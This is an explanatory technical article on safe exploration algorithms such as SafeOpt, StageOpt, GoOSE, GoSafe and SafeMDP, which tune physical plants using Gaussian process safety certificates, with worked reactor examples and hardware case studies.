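# Safe exploration algorithms that grow a certified safe set, and what happens when the plant or its operators change

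## Learning on a running plant without leaving safe conditions

Safe exploration algorithms tune a physical system by experimenting on it while it runs, trying only conditions that a statistical model predicts to be safe with a stated probability. They start from a few conditions that engineers already trust, measure how far the system is from its limits, and use those measurements to widen the range of conditions they may try. Researchers have tuned quadrotors, legged robots, electric drives and particle accelerators this way. Many of the algorithms build on Bayesian optimization, a method for expensive experiments that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial.

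Operators often run chemical plants with a margin that protects product quality but uses extra energy. Evonik's *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026) describes software that recommends more efficient operating points at the chemical company's sites in Marl and Antwerp. In the first applications, steam consumption fell by about six percent. Evonik's engineers did most of the learning away from the plant by simulating more than a million operating scenarios with a physical model they had checked against plant data, then training fast prediction models on the results. Past operating records would not have been enough, because they cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in.

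Many plants have no such model, and Krishnamoorthy (2024), in *ECCBO*, says the work of building and maintaining a model is one of the main obstacles to optimizing plants in operation. Without a model, operators learn what an untried operating point does by trying it. Ordinary Bayesian optimization is risky here because its next trial can jump across the whole range to a point that breaks a safety limit. On a particle accelerator, bad parameter values can cause beam losses that damage the machine (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022, *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*). Protection systems normally stop the beam first, but restarting it takes time.

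### Settings, states and safety functions

A *setting* is what the optimizer chooses, such as the gains of a controller or the target temperature of a reactor. It stays fixed for the length of one trial. The *state* is the physical condition of the plant at a moment: its temperatures, pressures and flows. A setting influences the state without fixing it, because the state also depends on where the plant started and on disturbances from outside. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, write the relation as

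$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $w_t$ a disturbance, and $u_t$ the input that a controller computes from past measurements and from its setting, here called $a$. An optimizer of settings does not need to know $f$. It works with what each trial returns, namely a measure of performance and one or more measures of safety.

The *safety function* $g(a)$ is the room left before a limit when the plant runs at setting $a$. The plant is at the limit when $g(a)$ is zero and past it when $g(a)$ is negative. Since the state changes throughout a trial, $g$ has to summarize a whole run in one number, and the choice of summary determines what a certificate covers. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) gives the example of a robot near an obstacle, where $g$ can be the smallest distance between the two during the run.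 Krishnamoorthy instead checks the limits only after the plant has settled, so a reactor that overshoots its pressure limit on the way to a new operating point could still count as safe.

Most plants have several limits and therefore several safety functions. Kirschner and colleagues used 224 safety functions, mostly built from currents, temperatures and beam losses, on the High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland. Where a signal had a warning level below the level that stops the beam, they placed the safety function's zero at the warning level.

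The *safe region* is the set of settings at which every safety function is at or above zero. Nobody knows the whole region beforehand, but engineers need an *initial safe set*, one or more settings that they know to be safe before learning starts, because otherwise the first trial might be unsafe. These settings may perform poorly. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics they often come from a simulation or knowledge of the machine. The *certified safe set* begins as the initial safe set and grows to include every other setting that the algorithm can show to be safe with the stated probability.

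### Predicting the safety function with a Gaussian process

To say anything about a setting that nobody has tried, an algorithm needs a model that links it to settings already measured. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. It treats the values of $g$ at different settings as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. Before any measurement this distribution is the *prior*. It has a mean, which most users set to zero or another constant, and a *kernel* $k(a,a')$, which gives the covariance between the values of $g$ at two settings. A common kernel is the squared exponential,

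$$k(a,a') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-a')^2}{\ell^2}\right),$$

in which nearby settings have similar values and distant ones have little to do with each other. The lengthscale $\ell$ determines what counts as near.

Suppose the plant has now run at $n$ settings and returned noisy measurements $y_n$ of the safety function. Combining them with the prior gives the *posterior*, which at any setting $a$ is again a normal distribution. For a prior mean of zero, its mean and standard deviation are

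$$\mu_n(a) = k_n(a)^{\top}\left(K_n + \eta^2 I\right)^{-1} y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n(a) = \sqrt{k(a,a) - k_n(a)^{\top}\left(K_n + \eta^2 I\right)^{-1} k_n(a)}.$$

Here $k_n(a)$ lists the kernel values between $a$ and each measured setting, $K_n$ is the matrix of kernel values among the measured settings, $\eta^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The standard deviation starts at its prior value and shrinks near settings already tried. With the kernel and noise level fixed, it depends on which settings were measured, not on the measured values.

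In a hypothetical reactor, the setting is a temperature and the safety function is the distance, in bar, to a pressure limit. The prior standard deviation is 1 bar, the lengthscale is 10 °C and the noise variance is 0.01. One trial at 150 °C measures a distance of 1.5 bar. At 153 °C, the kernel value is 0.91, and the model predicts 1.36 bar with a standard deviation of 0.42 bar. At 158 °C, the kernel value falls to 0.53 and the prediction to 0.78 bar, while the standard deviation rises to 0.85 bar.

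The *confidence interval* is the range in which the model places the safety function with high probability. It is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\mu_n(a) \pm \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(a).$$

With a multiplier of 2, the interval runs from 0.53 to 2.19 bar at 153 °C and from −0.92 to 2.49 bar at 158 °C. The prediction is positive at both temperatures, but a temperature counts as safe only if the lower end of its interval is above zero, so 153 °C counts as safe and 158 °C does not.

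That lower end depends heavily on the lengthscale. If the engineer had assumed 20 degrees instead of 10, the same single measurement would have put the lower end at 0.21 bar for 158 °C, and the optimizer could have tried that temperature. Kirschner and colleagues plot an example of this on an artificial function. Because the lengthscale was too long, the model marked an unsafe stretch as safe after the first measurement, and a later trial crossed the limit.

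### How irregular the safety function may be

If the safety function can vary arbitrarily between measured settings, no finite number of measurements can show that an untried setting is safe. The algorithms therefore assume a limit on how irregular the function can be, expressed in one or both of two ways.

The simpler is the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, an upper limit on how fast the function can change per unit of distance between settings:

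$$|g(a) - g(a')| \le L\,\|a - a'\|.$$

If the reactor's margin cannot change by more than 0.2 bar per degree, and the lower end of the interval at 150 °C is 1.29 bar, then every temperature within six degrees is also safe. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for certifying settings, combined such a bound, $L$, with confidence intervals from a Gaussian process. Finding a trustworthy value of $L$ for a real machine is harder than using it. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating it with a sensitivity analysis or a simulation.

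The other limit applies to the function's *RKHS norm*. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the family of functions that belongs to a given kernel. The norm is large when a function takes large values or is not smooth, as *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains. For the usual kernels, *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) attributes the growth to rapid oscillations. A function with a large norm therefore suits the kernel poorly, because it is more irregular than the kernel implies.

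A bound $B$ on this norm is what turns the confidence interval into a guarantee. For a single modelled function, the result that Berkenkamp and colleagues use sets the multiplier to

$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4\eta\sqrt{\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\eta$ now bounds the spread of the noise, $\delta$ is the failure probability that the user will accept, and $\gamma_{n-1}$ is the most information that $n-1$ measurements could give about the function. With this multiplier the intervals contain the true function at all settings and in all rounds together, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, then, the 95 percent covers the whole campaign of experiments rather than each trial separately. The result does not require the function to be random. An adversary could have picked it, so long as its norm stays below $B$.

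In practice hardly anyone knows $B$. Stenger and colleagues report that most applications fix the multiplier at a constant such as 2 or 3, and Kirschner and colleagues used 1 on the accelerators. With such a constant the theorem often no longer applies, though the algorithm may still be usefully cautious.

### Safe optimization and constrained optimization

Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026), in *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, distinguish two kinds of method for handling limits that are unknown in advance, mainly by when the limits must hold. *Constrained* optimization requires only the final answer to respect the limits, while *safe* optimization also requires every trial along the way to respect them, with high probability. If the limit is a critical reactor temperature, constrained optimization is adequate in a simulator,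 where overheating does no damage, but not on the real reactor.

A standard constrained method multiplies the expected benefit of a trial by the estimated probability that the trial stays within the limits. Krishnamoorthy objects that this probability becomes reliable at a given point only once the plant has run there, so some trials will break the limits, with no bound on the total. Other methods give the optimizer a budget of violations, which places them between standard constrained methods and those that aim to avoid violations entirely.

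The trials at HIPA tested the difference on real hardware. In one session, Kirschner and colleagues adjusted five magnets at low beam intensity, from a deliberately poor starting point. Nelder–Mead, a classical search method, tripped the protection system at step 12, and Bayesian optimization without safety limits tripped it at step 19. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, crossed a warning level without stopping the beam. The safe variants reached about the same final losses as CMA-ES and caused no trips. At full production intensity, with 16 magnets, CMA-ES and one of the safe variants tripped the machine, while another safe variant finished two runs without interruption. The researchers suspected that their modelling caused the safe variant's failure, because they had merged all 224 signals into one function by taking the largest, which can make the function jagged, and had left no extra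 margin for noise. The trials are good evidence that safe optimization can work on a production machine, but with so few runs they give little indication of how often it fails.

Krishnamoorthy points out that this caution may make the certified safe set grow very slowly. The best setting overall may also lie in a part of the safe region that no sequence of certified steps can reach from the initial safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore measure their algorithm against the best *reachable* setting.

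Some plants can avoid certification. Krishnamoorthy proposes giving each limit a simple feedback controller and letting the optimizer choose only the margin that controller keeps from the limit. Once the plant has settled, no margin in the permitted range can break a limit, even if the Gaussian process is inaccurate. This requires instruments that measure the limited quantities in real time and controllers that hold them at their targets. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a tool at the SuperKEKB accelerator in Japan that gradually widens the search range in directions that improve injection and changes the machine in small steps. Both rules are sensible, but by themselves they do not give a probability that the next trial will be safe.

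### Certificates and change

The methods described so far assume that the safety function stays fixed while the algorithm learns it, but a real plant can change. *Safe Optimization of an Industrial Refrigeration Process* (2022) starts from the problem that the characteristics of industrial machinery may be unknown or may shift with wear and tear, and Stenger and colleagues warn that such shifts can make any collected data outdated. The HIPA trials were less exposed to drift because feedback loops hold the accelerator's beam current and orbit steady.

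Operators also change. At Evonik's plants, they make the final decision on every recommendation. On many plants, safety depends on someone noticing trouble and bringing the plant back to safe conditions. The operators' recovery capacity, meaning how quickly and reliably they can do this, is therefore one of the conditions under which a setting was safe.

*Stationarity* is the assumption that the safety function, the dynamics and the way back to safety do not change over time. The formulas for the posterior mean and standard deviation depend implicitly on this assumption. They include the setting of each measurement but not its date, so a reading from before a compressor wore down carries the same weight as one from this morning. For every algorithm that grows a certified safe set, this raises the question of how far its certificates can be trusted after the plant or its operators change.

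## Certifying new settings from measurements of old ones

SafeOpt certifies untried settings with the Lipschitz argument from the reactor example, where the margin at 150 °C was large enough to certify every temperature within six degrees. The plant can run at one of those temperatures next, and SafeOpt can use the new measurement to certify settings further out. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the algorithm for cases where the same function measures performance and safety, such as a therapy whose effect must never drop below a minimum. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to any number of separate safety functions, and the steps below follow their version.

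### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of settings, usually a grid. It models the performance $f(a)$ and each safety function $g_1, \dots, g_q$ with a Gaussian process. Before trial $n$ it computes a confidence interval for every function at every setting, and intersects that interval with the ones from earlier rounds:

$$C_n^i(a) = C_{n-1}^i(a) \cap \left[\mu_{n-1}^i(a) \pm \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_{n-1}^i(a)\right].$$

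If a margin's interval is 0.4 to 1.6 bar in one round and 0.2 to 1.3 bar in the next, SafeOpt keeps the overlap, 0.4 to 1.3 bar. The lower end $l_n^i(a)$ can therefore only rise and the upper end $u_n^i(a)$ can only fall, so a certified setting stays certified. This is harmless on a fixed plant but not on one that changes. For settings in the initial safe set, the safety intervals start at zero and have no upper end, because engineers have already vouched for those settings.

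The algorithm then enlarges the certified safe set $S_n$. A setting $a'$ joins if, for every safety function $i$, some setting $a$ that is already certified satisfies

$$l_n^i(a) - L\,\|a - a'\| \ge 0.$$

The left side is the smallest margin that $a'$ could have, given the worst plausible margin at $a$ and the fastest possible decline between $a$ and $a'$. Different measured settings may certify different limits. For example, one may show that $a'$ respects the temperature limit and another that it respects the pressure limit.

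SafeOpt next has to decide where in $S_n$ to run the plant, and it considers only settings that could be useful in one of two ways. The *potential maximizers* $M_n$ might have the best performance in the certified set:

$$M_n = \left\{a \in S_n : u_n^f(a) \ge \max_{a' \in S_n} l_n^f(a')\right\}.$$

SafeOpt can ignore a setting outside $M_n$ as a candidate for the optimum, because even its most favourable plausible performance is worse than what another setting almost certainly delivers. The *expanders* $G_n$ are certified settings whose measurement could allow further settings to be certified. A setting $a$ is an expander if there is an uncertified setting $a'$ and a safety function $i$ with

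$$u_n^i(a) - L\,\|a - a'\| \ge 0.$$

This is the certification rule with the upper end of the interval in place of the lower one, so it assumes the measurement comes out as well as it plausibly could. The algorithm picks the maximizer or expander with the widest interval for any function. The plant runs at that setting, and the measurements update the models for the next round.

Early trials mostly expand the certified set, since the most uncertain settings in it tend to lie at its edge. Later trials alternate between expanding the set and refining the estimate of the optimum. At any point the operator can ask for the best setting so far, and SafeOpt returns the certified setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

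SafeOpt's use of expanders distinguishes it from a simpler rule that Sui and colleagues call Safe-UCB. Safe-UCB also stays inside the certified set, but always tries the setting with the highest upper bound on performance. In simulations on 100 random functions, each with 100 different starting points, Safe-UCB performed worse on average than SafeOpt. It sometimes skipped poorly performing settings at the edge of the set, so it never found the better settings beyond them.

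### How far certification can reach

The limit on what certified steps can reach has an exact definition. Suppose an algorithm could learn the safety functions to within an error $\epsilon$ everywhere in a certified set $S$. In one step it could enlarge that set to

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \left\{a : \text{for every } i \text{ there is } a' \in S \text{ with } g_i(a') - \epsilon - L\,\|a - a'\| \ge 0\right\}.$$

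Applying the same operation to the result, again and again until nothing more joins, gives the *reachable set* $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$, where $S_0$ is the initial safe set. An algorithm that relies on the Lipschitz constant and knows the safety functions only to within $\epsilon$ cannot certify anything outside it. SafeOpt's benchmark is therefore the best performance within the reachable set,

$$f_\epsilon^* = \max_{a \in \bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)} f(a).$$

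For example, an invented machine has one setting $a$ and a true margin of $g(a) = 0.55(6 - a)$. It is safe up to $a = 6$, but the algorithm is not given this limit. The algorithm starts from $a = 0$ and uses a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is valid because the true margin falls by only 0.55 per unit. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example omits the Gaussian process, and each measurement gives an interval of 0.1 on either side of the true margin. The algorithm always measures at the furthest certified setting.

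| Setting measured | True margin | Lower end of interval | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 3.20 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 4.64 |
| 4.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 5.29 |
| 5.29 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 5.58 |
| 5.58 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 5.71 |

The steps get shorter because less margin remains. Certification cannot go past about 5.82, where the true margin is 0.1 and the lower end of the interval is zero. Each measurement closes 55 percent of the remaining distance to that point.

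A larger, more cautious Lipschitz constant slows this down. With $L = 2$, each measurement closes only 27.5 percent of the distance. On a grid, a larger constant also leaves more safe settings uncertified, because a step too short to reach the next grid point certifies nothing new. If the settings are 0.1 apart, certification stops at 5.7 with $L = 1$ and at 5.5 with $L = 2$. A constant that is too small is worse, because with $L = 0.5$ the first measurement would certify settings up to 6.4, beyond the real limit.

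The figure of 5.82 also depends on the intervals being centred on the true margin, and real intervals may not be. If every reading were 0.1 too low, the lower ends would lie 0.2 below the truth and certification would stop at about 5.64. If every reading were 0.1 too high, certification would approach 6 without passing it. The theorem for SafeOpt has to cover the worst case, so its $\epsilon$ refers to the full width of the interval, here 0.2, and the set it guarantees to certify ends at 5.64.

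### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes that the functions' norm stays below $B$, that the Lipschitz constant is valid, that the initial safe set really is safe, and that $\beta_n$ follows the formula for a guaranteed confidence interval, with the information term counted over all $q + 1$ functions. Let $\hat{a}_n$ be SafeOpt's best setting so far. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, both of these statements hold:

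- Safety: $g_i(a_n) \ge 0$ for every safety function $i$ and every trial $n \ge 1$.
- Near-optimality: $f(\hat{a}_n) \ge f_\epsilon^* - \epsilon$ for every $n \ge n^*$.

Here $n^*$ is the smallest positive whole number that satisfies the sample condition

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\,\gamma_{(q+1)n^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\left(|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1\right)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\ln(1 + \eta^{-2})},$$

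where $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings that certification could reach with perfect measurements, and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are the noise bound and the information term from the formula for $\beta_n$.

Safety follows almost directly from the intervals, because as long as they all contain the true functions, the certification rule admits only settings whose true margin is at least zero. Near-optimality takes a longer argument. While the certified set stays the same, the maximizers and expanders can only become fewer, and repeated trials among them narrow their intervals. After enough trials, all these intervals are narrower than $\epsilon$. If an uncertified setting were still within one step of $R_\epsilon$, the certified settings that put it within reach would be expanders. The lower ends of their intervals would then be within $\epsilon$ of the truth, so SafeOpt would already have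 certified the setting. Therefore, either the set has grown or no reachable setting is left to certify. The set can grow at most once for each reachable setting, which is why the number of reachable settings appears in the condition.

The sample condition is far too pessimistic for planning. With a single modelled function, 100 reachable settings, noise of 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, it requires roughly 790,000 trials even if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stay at 9 and 5. An operator can stop sooner, because SafeOpt does not need $\epsilon$ as an input and the near-optimality statement applies once the widest interval among the maximizers and expanders has shrunk to $\epsilon$.

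The required intervals have also become much narrower since 2015. The original theorem used $\beta_n = 2B + 300\,\gamma_n \ln^3(n/\delta)$. At the tenth trial, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_n = 5$, the interval extends more than 470 standard deviations to either side of the mean. The later formula that Berkenkamp and colleagues use gives $B + 1.2$ standard deviations for the same values and noise of 0.1.

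Sui and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on real data, where its assumptions may not hold exactly. One test used film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold, and another used 351 recorded spinal cord stimulations in rats. Ordinary Bayesian optimization soon chose films and stimulations below the threshold. On the film data, SafeOpt also made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

### Doing without a Lipschitz constant

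Besides being hard to find, $L$ is partly redundant, because the kernel already says how quickly the safety function is likely to change. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, therefore dropped it. Their version certifies a setting by the lower end of its own confidence interval, as the reactor example did for 153 °C. In the version for several safety functions,

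$$S_n = S_0 \cup \left\{a : l_n^i(a) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i\right\},$$

and $l_n^i$ comes from the latest interval alone, without intersecting it with earlier ones. The certified set can now shrink when a measurement disappoints, except that the initial safe set always stays in it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that the safety guarantee still holds after this change, but they no longer had a proof that the algorithm explores the whole reachable set. Sui and colleagues had already described a compromise that certifies a setting if either of the two rules does, and they proved both guarantees for that version, with a larger bound on the number of trials. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that $B$ can serve as the Lipschitz constant if distance is measured through the kernel. This removes one assumption, but the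 engineer still needs a value for $B$, and in their experiments they used the confidence intervals directly.

Without $L$, the algorithm finds expanders, the settings where a trial might enlarge the safe set, by simulating a measurement. It adds an artificial, noise-free reading at the upper end of a setting's interval, recomputes the model, and checks whether any new setting would pass. In the reactor example, the model had certified 153 °C but not 158 °C. If a trial at 153 °C read 2.19 bar, the top of its interval, the lower end at 158 °C would rise from −0.92 to 1.34 bar and 158 °C would pass, so 153 °C is an expander. One trial at an expander is often not enough to enlarge the set. If the trial at 153 °C instead read 1.36 bar, as the model predicts, the lower end at 158 °C would rise only to −0.17 bar, which is too low to certify it.

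Recomputing the model for every candidate is slow. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) identifies this as the step that takes the most computation and replaces the grid search with a series of optimization problems. Berkenkamp and colleagues check settings in order of decreasing uncertainty, skip any less uncertain than the best maximizer, and stop at the first expander. They can do this because the algorithm will only run the most uncertain candidate. A 2017 version uses swarms of moving points to search for maximizers and expanders, according to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021).

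### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

Berkenkamp and colleagues' first test on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, used the version without a Lipschitz constant. The drone had to move one metre sideways within a five-second trial. The optimizer chose two gains from a grid of 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. One gain set how strongly the drone reacted to position error, and the other set how strongly it reacted to speed.

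The only safety function was based on performance. It required the cost of a flight to stay within a threshold slightly looser than the initial controller's cost. The slack was necessary because a starting point exactly at the limit leaves no margin for certifying its neighbours. With intervals of two standard deviations, the algorithm ran 30 trials, found a fast and smooth controller, and never exceeded the threshold. The first few trials stayed close to the starting gains, the next ones spread out coarsely, and the last ones clustered around the optimum. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun in the far corner of the grid, where the model was most uncertain and the controller was unstable.

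Performance was a poor measure of safety for a more sophisticated controller. In their follow-up work, Berkenkamp and colleagues scored flights only by how closely the drone followed its target position. The optimizer moved towards controllers that reacted very quickly and amplified measurement noise, and the drone crashed. The researchers then added a second safety function, which limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. The manoeuvre is hard to fly below 0.4, so the margin was rarely more than 0.1. This time the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it reached the limit, and improved performance by increasing the damping instead.

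In a third task, the experimenters flew a circle with a radius of one metre at 1 m/s. They kept the angular velocity limit and added a limit of 0.2 m on the average tracking error. Every trial stayed within both limits. By treating speed as a measured condition in the model, they then raised the speed step by step to 1.8 m/s.

These flights show that the method can work on hardware with fast, partly unknown dynamics, using a simple guess for the model's parameters. But they all used one type of drone in a laboratory with motion capture, and were too few to check a failure probability of a few percent. The crash is at least as informative for a plant engineer. The algorithm could not have prevented it, because the safety function did not measure what went wrong.

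### Spending fewer trials on the edge of the set

Each trial takes time and wears the machine. SafeOpt uses many trials to expand the certified set in every direction, even those where there is nothing to gain. Several variants are designed to avoid some of these trials.

StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), separates expansion from optimization. It first runs only expanders, until their intervals are narrower than a chosen tolerance or the time allotted for expansion runs out. Then it optimizes performance within the certified set with any standard method. This helps when safety and performance have different units, because SafeOpt chooses trials by comparing the widths of their intervals, and there is no natural way to compare an uncertainty of two degrees with one of five newtons. Rescaling the intervals, as Berkenkamp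 and colleagues suggest, also addresses this problem. StageOpt also suits cases where safety is easier to measure than performance, for example when doctors can at first ask a patient only whether a treatment is comfortable.

In simulations where the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as performance did, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. Sui and colleagues then used it to choose electrode patterns for spinal cord stimulation, in 564 trials over ten weeks with one tetraplegic patient. It never tried an unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region, and after about 400, its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had chosen. The researchers acknowledge that the method assumed the patient's condition and response to stimulation would not improve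 during those ten weeks, which is a questionable assumption in a rehabilitation programme.

GoOSE, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, expands the certified set only when it needs to certify a setting suggested by an ordinary optimizer, which doesn't account for safety. If the suggestion is already certified, the plant runs it. Otherwise GoOSE measures certified settings that could help to certify the suggestion, gradually expanding the set towards it. To avoid pursuing a suggestion that it can never certify, GoOSE also keeps an *optimistic safe set* of all the settings that it might still be able to certify if the safety function were as high as the data allow. When a suggestion drops out of this set, GoOSE discards it and gets another from the optimizer.

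GoOSE has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt. In the worst case it needs as many trials as a method that explores everything, but only if the optimizer keeps selecting settings that require that much exploration. GoOSE also applies the certification rule repeatedly within a single round. If existing measurements certify one setting, and the bounds there certify the next, it accepts the whole chain.

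In tests on random functions of one and two variables, GoOSE converged faster than both SafeOpt and StageOpt. Its advantage was clearer with two variables, where the certified set has a longer edge and more trials can be wasted exploring it. But these tests used the same function for performance and safety, so the best setting was also the one furthest from the limit, which is about the most favourable case for an algorithm that avoids the edge. If a plant's most profitable operating point is right at a limit, GoOSE would have to explore much of the edge anyway and would probably save fewer trials.

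*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing measurements by how much they are expected to reveal about whether other settings are safe, instead of following the common practice of measuring where the model is most uncertain. Its criterion picks the pair of a certified setting $a$ and any other setting $z$ for which a measurement at $a$ is expected to give the most information about whether $g(z)$ is at or above zero. It combines this with a similar measure for the value of the optimum. The two approaches differ most when some settings give noisier measurements than others, because a noisy setting can stay very uncertain, so an algorithm that follows uncertainty may measure it repeatedly and learn little.

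The method does not need a Lipschitz constant or a separate definition of expanders, and it works on a continuous range instead of a grid. Bottero and colleagues proved that it eventually certifies the largest region that can be certified safely under their assumptions, and that it learns the best performance there to any desired precision. Like SafeOpt, it never withdraws a certificate, because each new safe set includes the previous one by definition.

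### Reaching safe regions that are not connected

All these variants grow outwards from the initial safe set, so a band of unsafe settings can stop them. *BOATS* (2024) raises this problem for the active control of thermoacoustic systems. In a combustion chamber, for example, heat and sound can reinforce each other until the pressure oscillates dangerously, and a controller has to damp the oscillation. SafeOpt can tune such a controller while the system runs, but it may miss a separate safe region if the initial safe set contains no setting there.

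Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get across the gap by using something that SafeOpt ignores. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. On a real machine a trial takes time, and somebody or something can watch the state and intervene before the machine reaches a limit. GoSafe therefore certifies pairs, each consisting of a setting and a state from which that setting is safe. It works in three stages:

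1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until there is nothing left to expand or improve.
2. It starts trials from other states as well, to learn from which states a known setting can keep the machine safe.
3. It tries settings that it has not certified, anywhere in the range, and watches the state throughout. If the state comes to the edge of the region that it knows how to handle, it switches to a backup setting that it has certified for that state.

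If a trial ends without GoSafe switching to the backup, the new setting is safe and GoSafe can begin expanding from there. If GoSafe had to switch, it records the trial as stopped and may try that setting again later, when it has found more states from which it can recover. The safety guarantee is the same as for SafeOpt. GoSafe will also find the best setting in the entire safe region, but only if the machine, running at that setting, stays within the states from which GoSafe has learned to recover. If the best setting takes the machine outside those states, even briefly, the backup interrupts every trial of it.

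Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright, with two controller gains to tune. After 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials of learning about other states, the algorithm searched the whole range of gains. The backup ended most of the trials in this search early, but the search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. A standard constrained method found a similarly good controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively.

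On this pendulum, the better region was barely worth the hundred or more additional trials. Whether it would be worth them on a plant depends on how good the first region is and how serious a failure would be. The method also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, because it has to learn about safety across all of them. A successor, GoSafeOpt, avoids some of this work. It stores states from earlier safe trials with the settings that were running, and uses those settings as backups. Both algorithms need sensors that track the state closely during a trial, and a backup setting that can still recover the machine from whatever state it has reached.

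## Certifying plant states and the way back from them

SafeOpt can judge each trial separately because the plant returns to the same starting condition before the next one. On many plants, an action has lasting effects that limit what the next action can achieve. A reactor can be well below its temperature limit but already hold so much unreacted material that the reaction makes heat faster than the cooling system removes it. The reactor satisfies every limit at that moment, but no available action will stop it from crossing one later.

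On such a plant, an algorithm has to certify each state together with a way back from it. Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of actions whose effects carry over. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt's approach to reinforcement learning with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. SafeMDP requires a finite number of states.

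### Safe, reachable and returnable

SafeMDP enters a state only if the state meets three conditions:

- *Safe*: the model shows that the safety function there is at or above zero, by SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule applied to states instead of settings.
- *Reachable*: a single action leads to it from a state that is already certified.
- *Returnable*: a safe path leads from it back to states already certified.

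The third condition has no counterpart in SafeOpt. Let $P$ be the states that meet the first condition, $S$ the states certified so far, and $f(x,u)$ the state that follows when the plant is in state $x$ and the controller takes action $u$. The *return operator* collects the states that are in $S$ or one step away from it:

$$R^{\text{ret}}(P, S) = S \cup \{x \in P : f(x,u) \in S \text{ for some action } u\}.$$

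Applying the operator again to the result adds the states that are two steps away, then three, and so on until nothing more joins. The final set, $\bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(P,S)$, contains every state that can get back to $S$ without leaving $P$. In round $n$, SafeMDP certifies the states that pass all three tests:

$$S_n = P_n \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S_{n-1}) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(P_n, S_{n-1}),$$

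where $R^{\text{reach}}(S_{n-1})$ contains $S_{n-1}$ and everything one action away from it.

A hypothetical reactor with five states shows how the tests interact. Only state A is certified at the start, and measurements have shown that B, C and D are also within the temperature limit.

| State | Condition of the reactor | Within the limit | Actions lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warm, no reactant | Yes | A, B or D |
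| B | Small amount of reactant | Yes | C |
| C | Feed stopped, cooling | Yes | A |
| D | Full load of reactant | Yes | E |
| E | Runaway reaction | No | none |

The first application of the return operator gives A and C, because C leads directly to A. The second adds B, which leads to C, and the third adds nothing. D is within the limit and one action away from A, but its only exit is E, so it is not returnable. In this round SafeMDP certifies A and B, since C is two actions away. In the next round it can reach C from B and certifies C too. It never enters D, though an algorithm that checked only the temperature limit could have gone there on its first move.

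To explore, SafeMDP picks the expander about which it is most uncertain, travels there by the shortest path through certified states, takes a measurement and updates the model. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it never visits an unsafe state, and that after a finite number of measurements the certified set satisfies

$$\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0) \subseteq S_n \subseteq \bar{R}_0(S_0).$$

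Here $\bar{R}_\epsilon$ is the reachable set from SafeOpt's theorem, with the reachable and returnable conditions added. SafeMDP therefore finds every state that certified steps can reach, to within $\epsilon$. The number of measurements satisfies almost the same condition as in SafeOpt. This number excludes the moves between measurements, which may take the system across the whole certified region.

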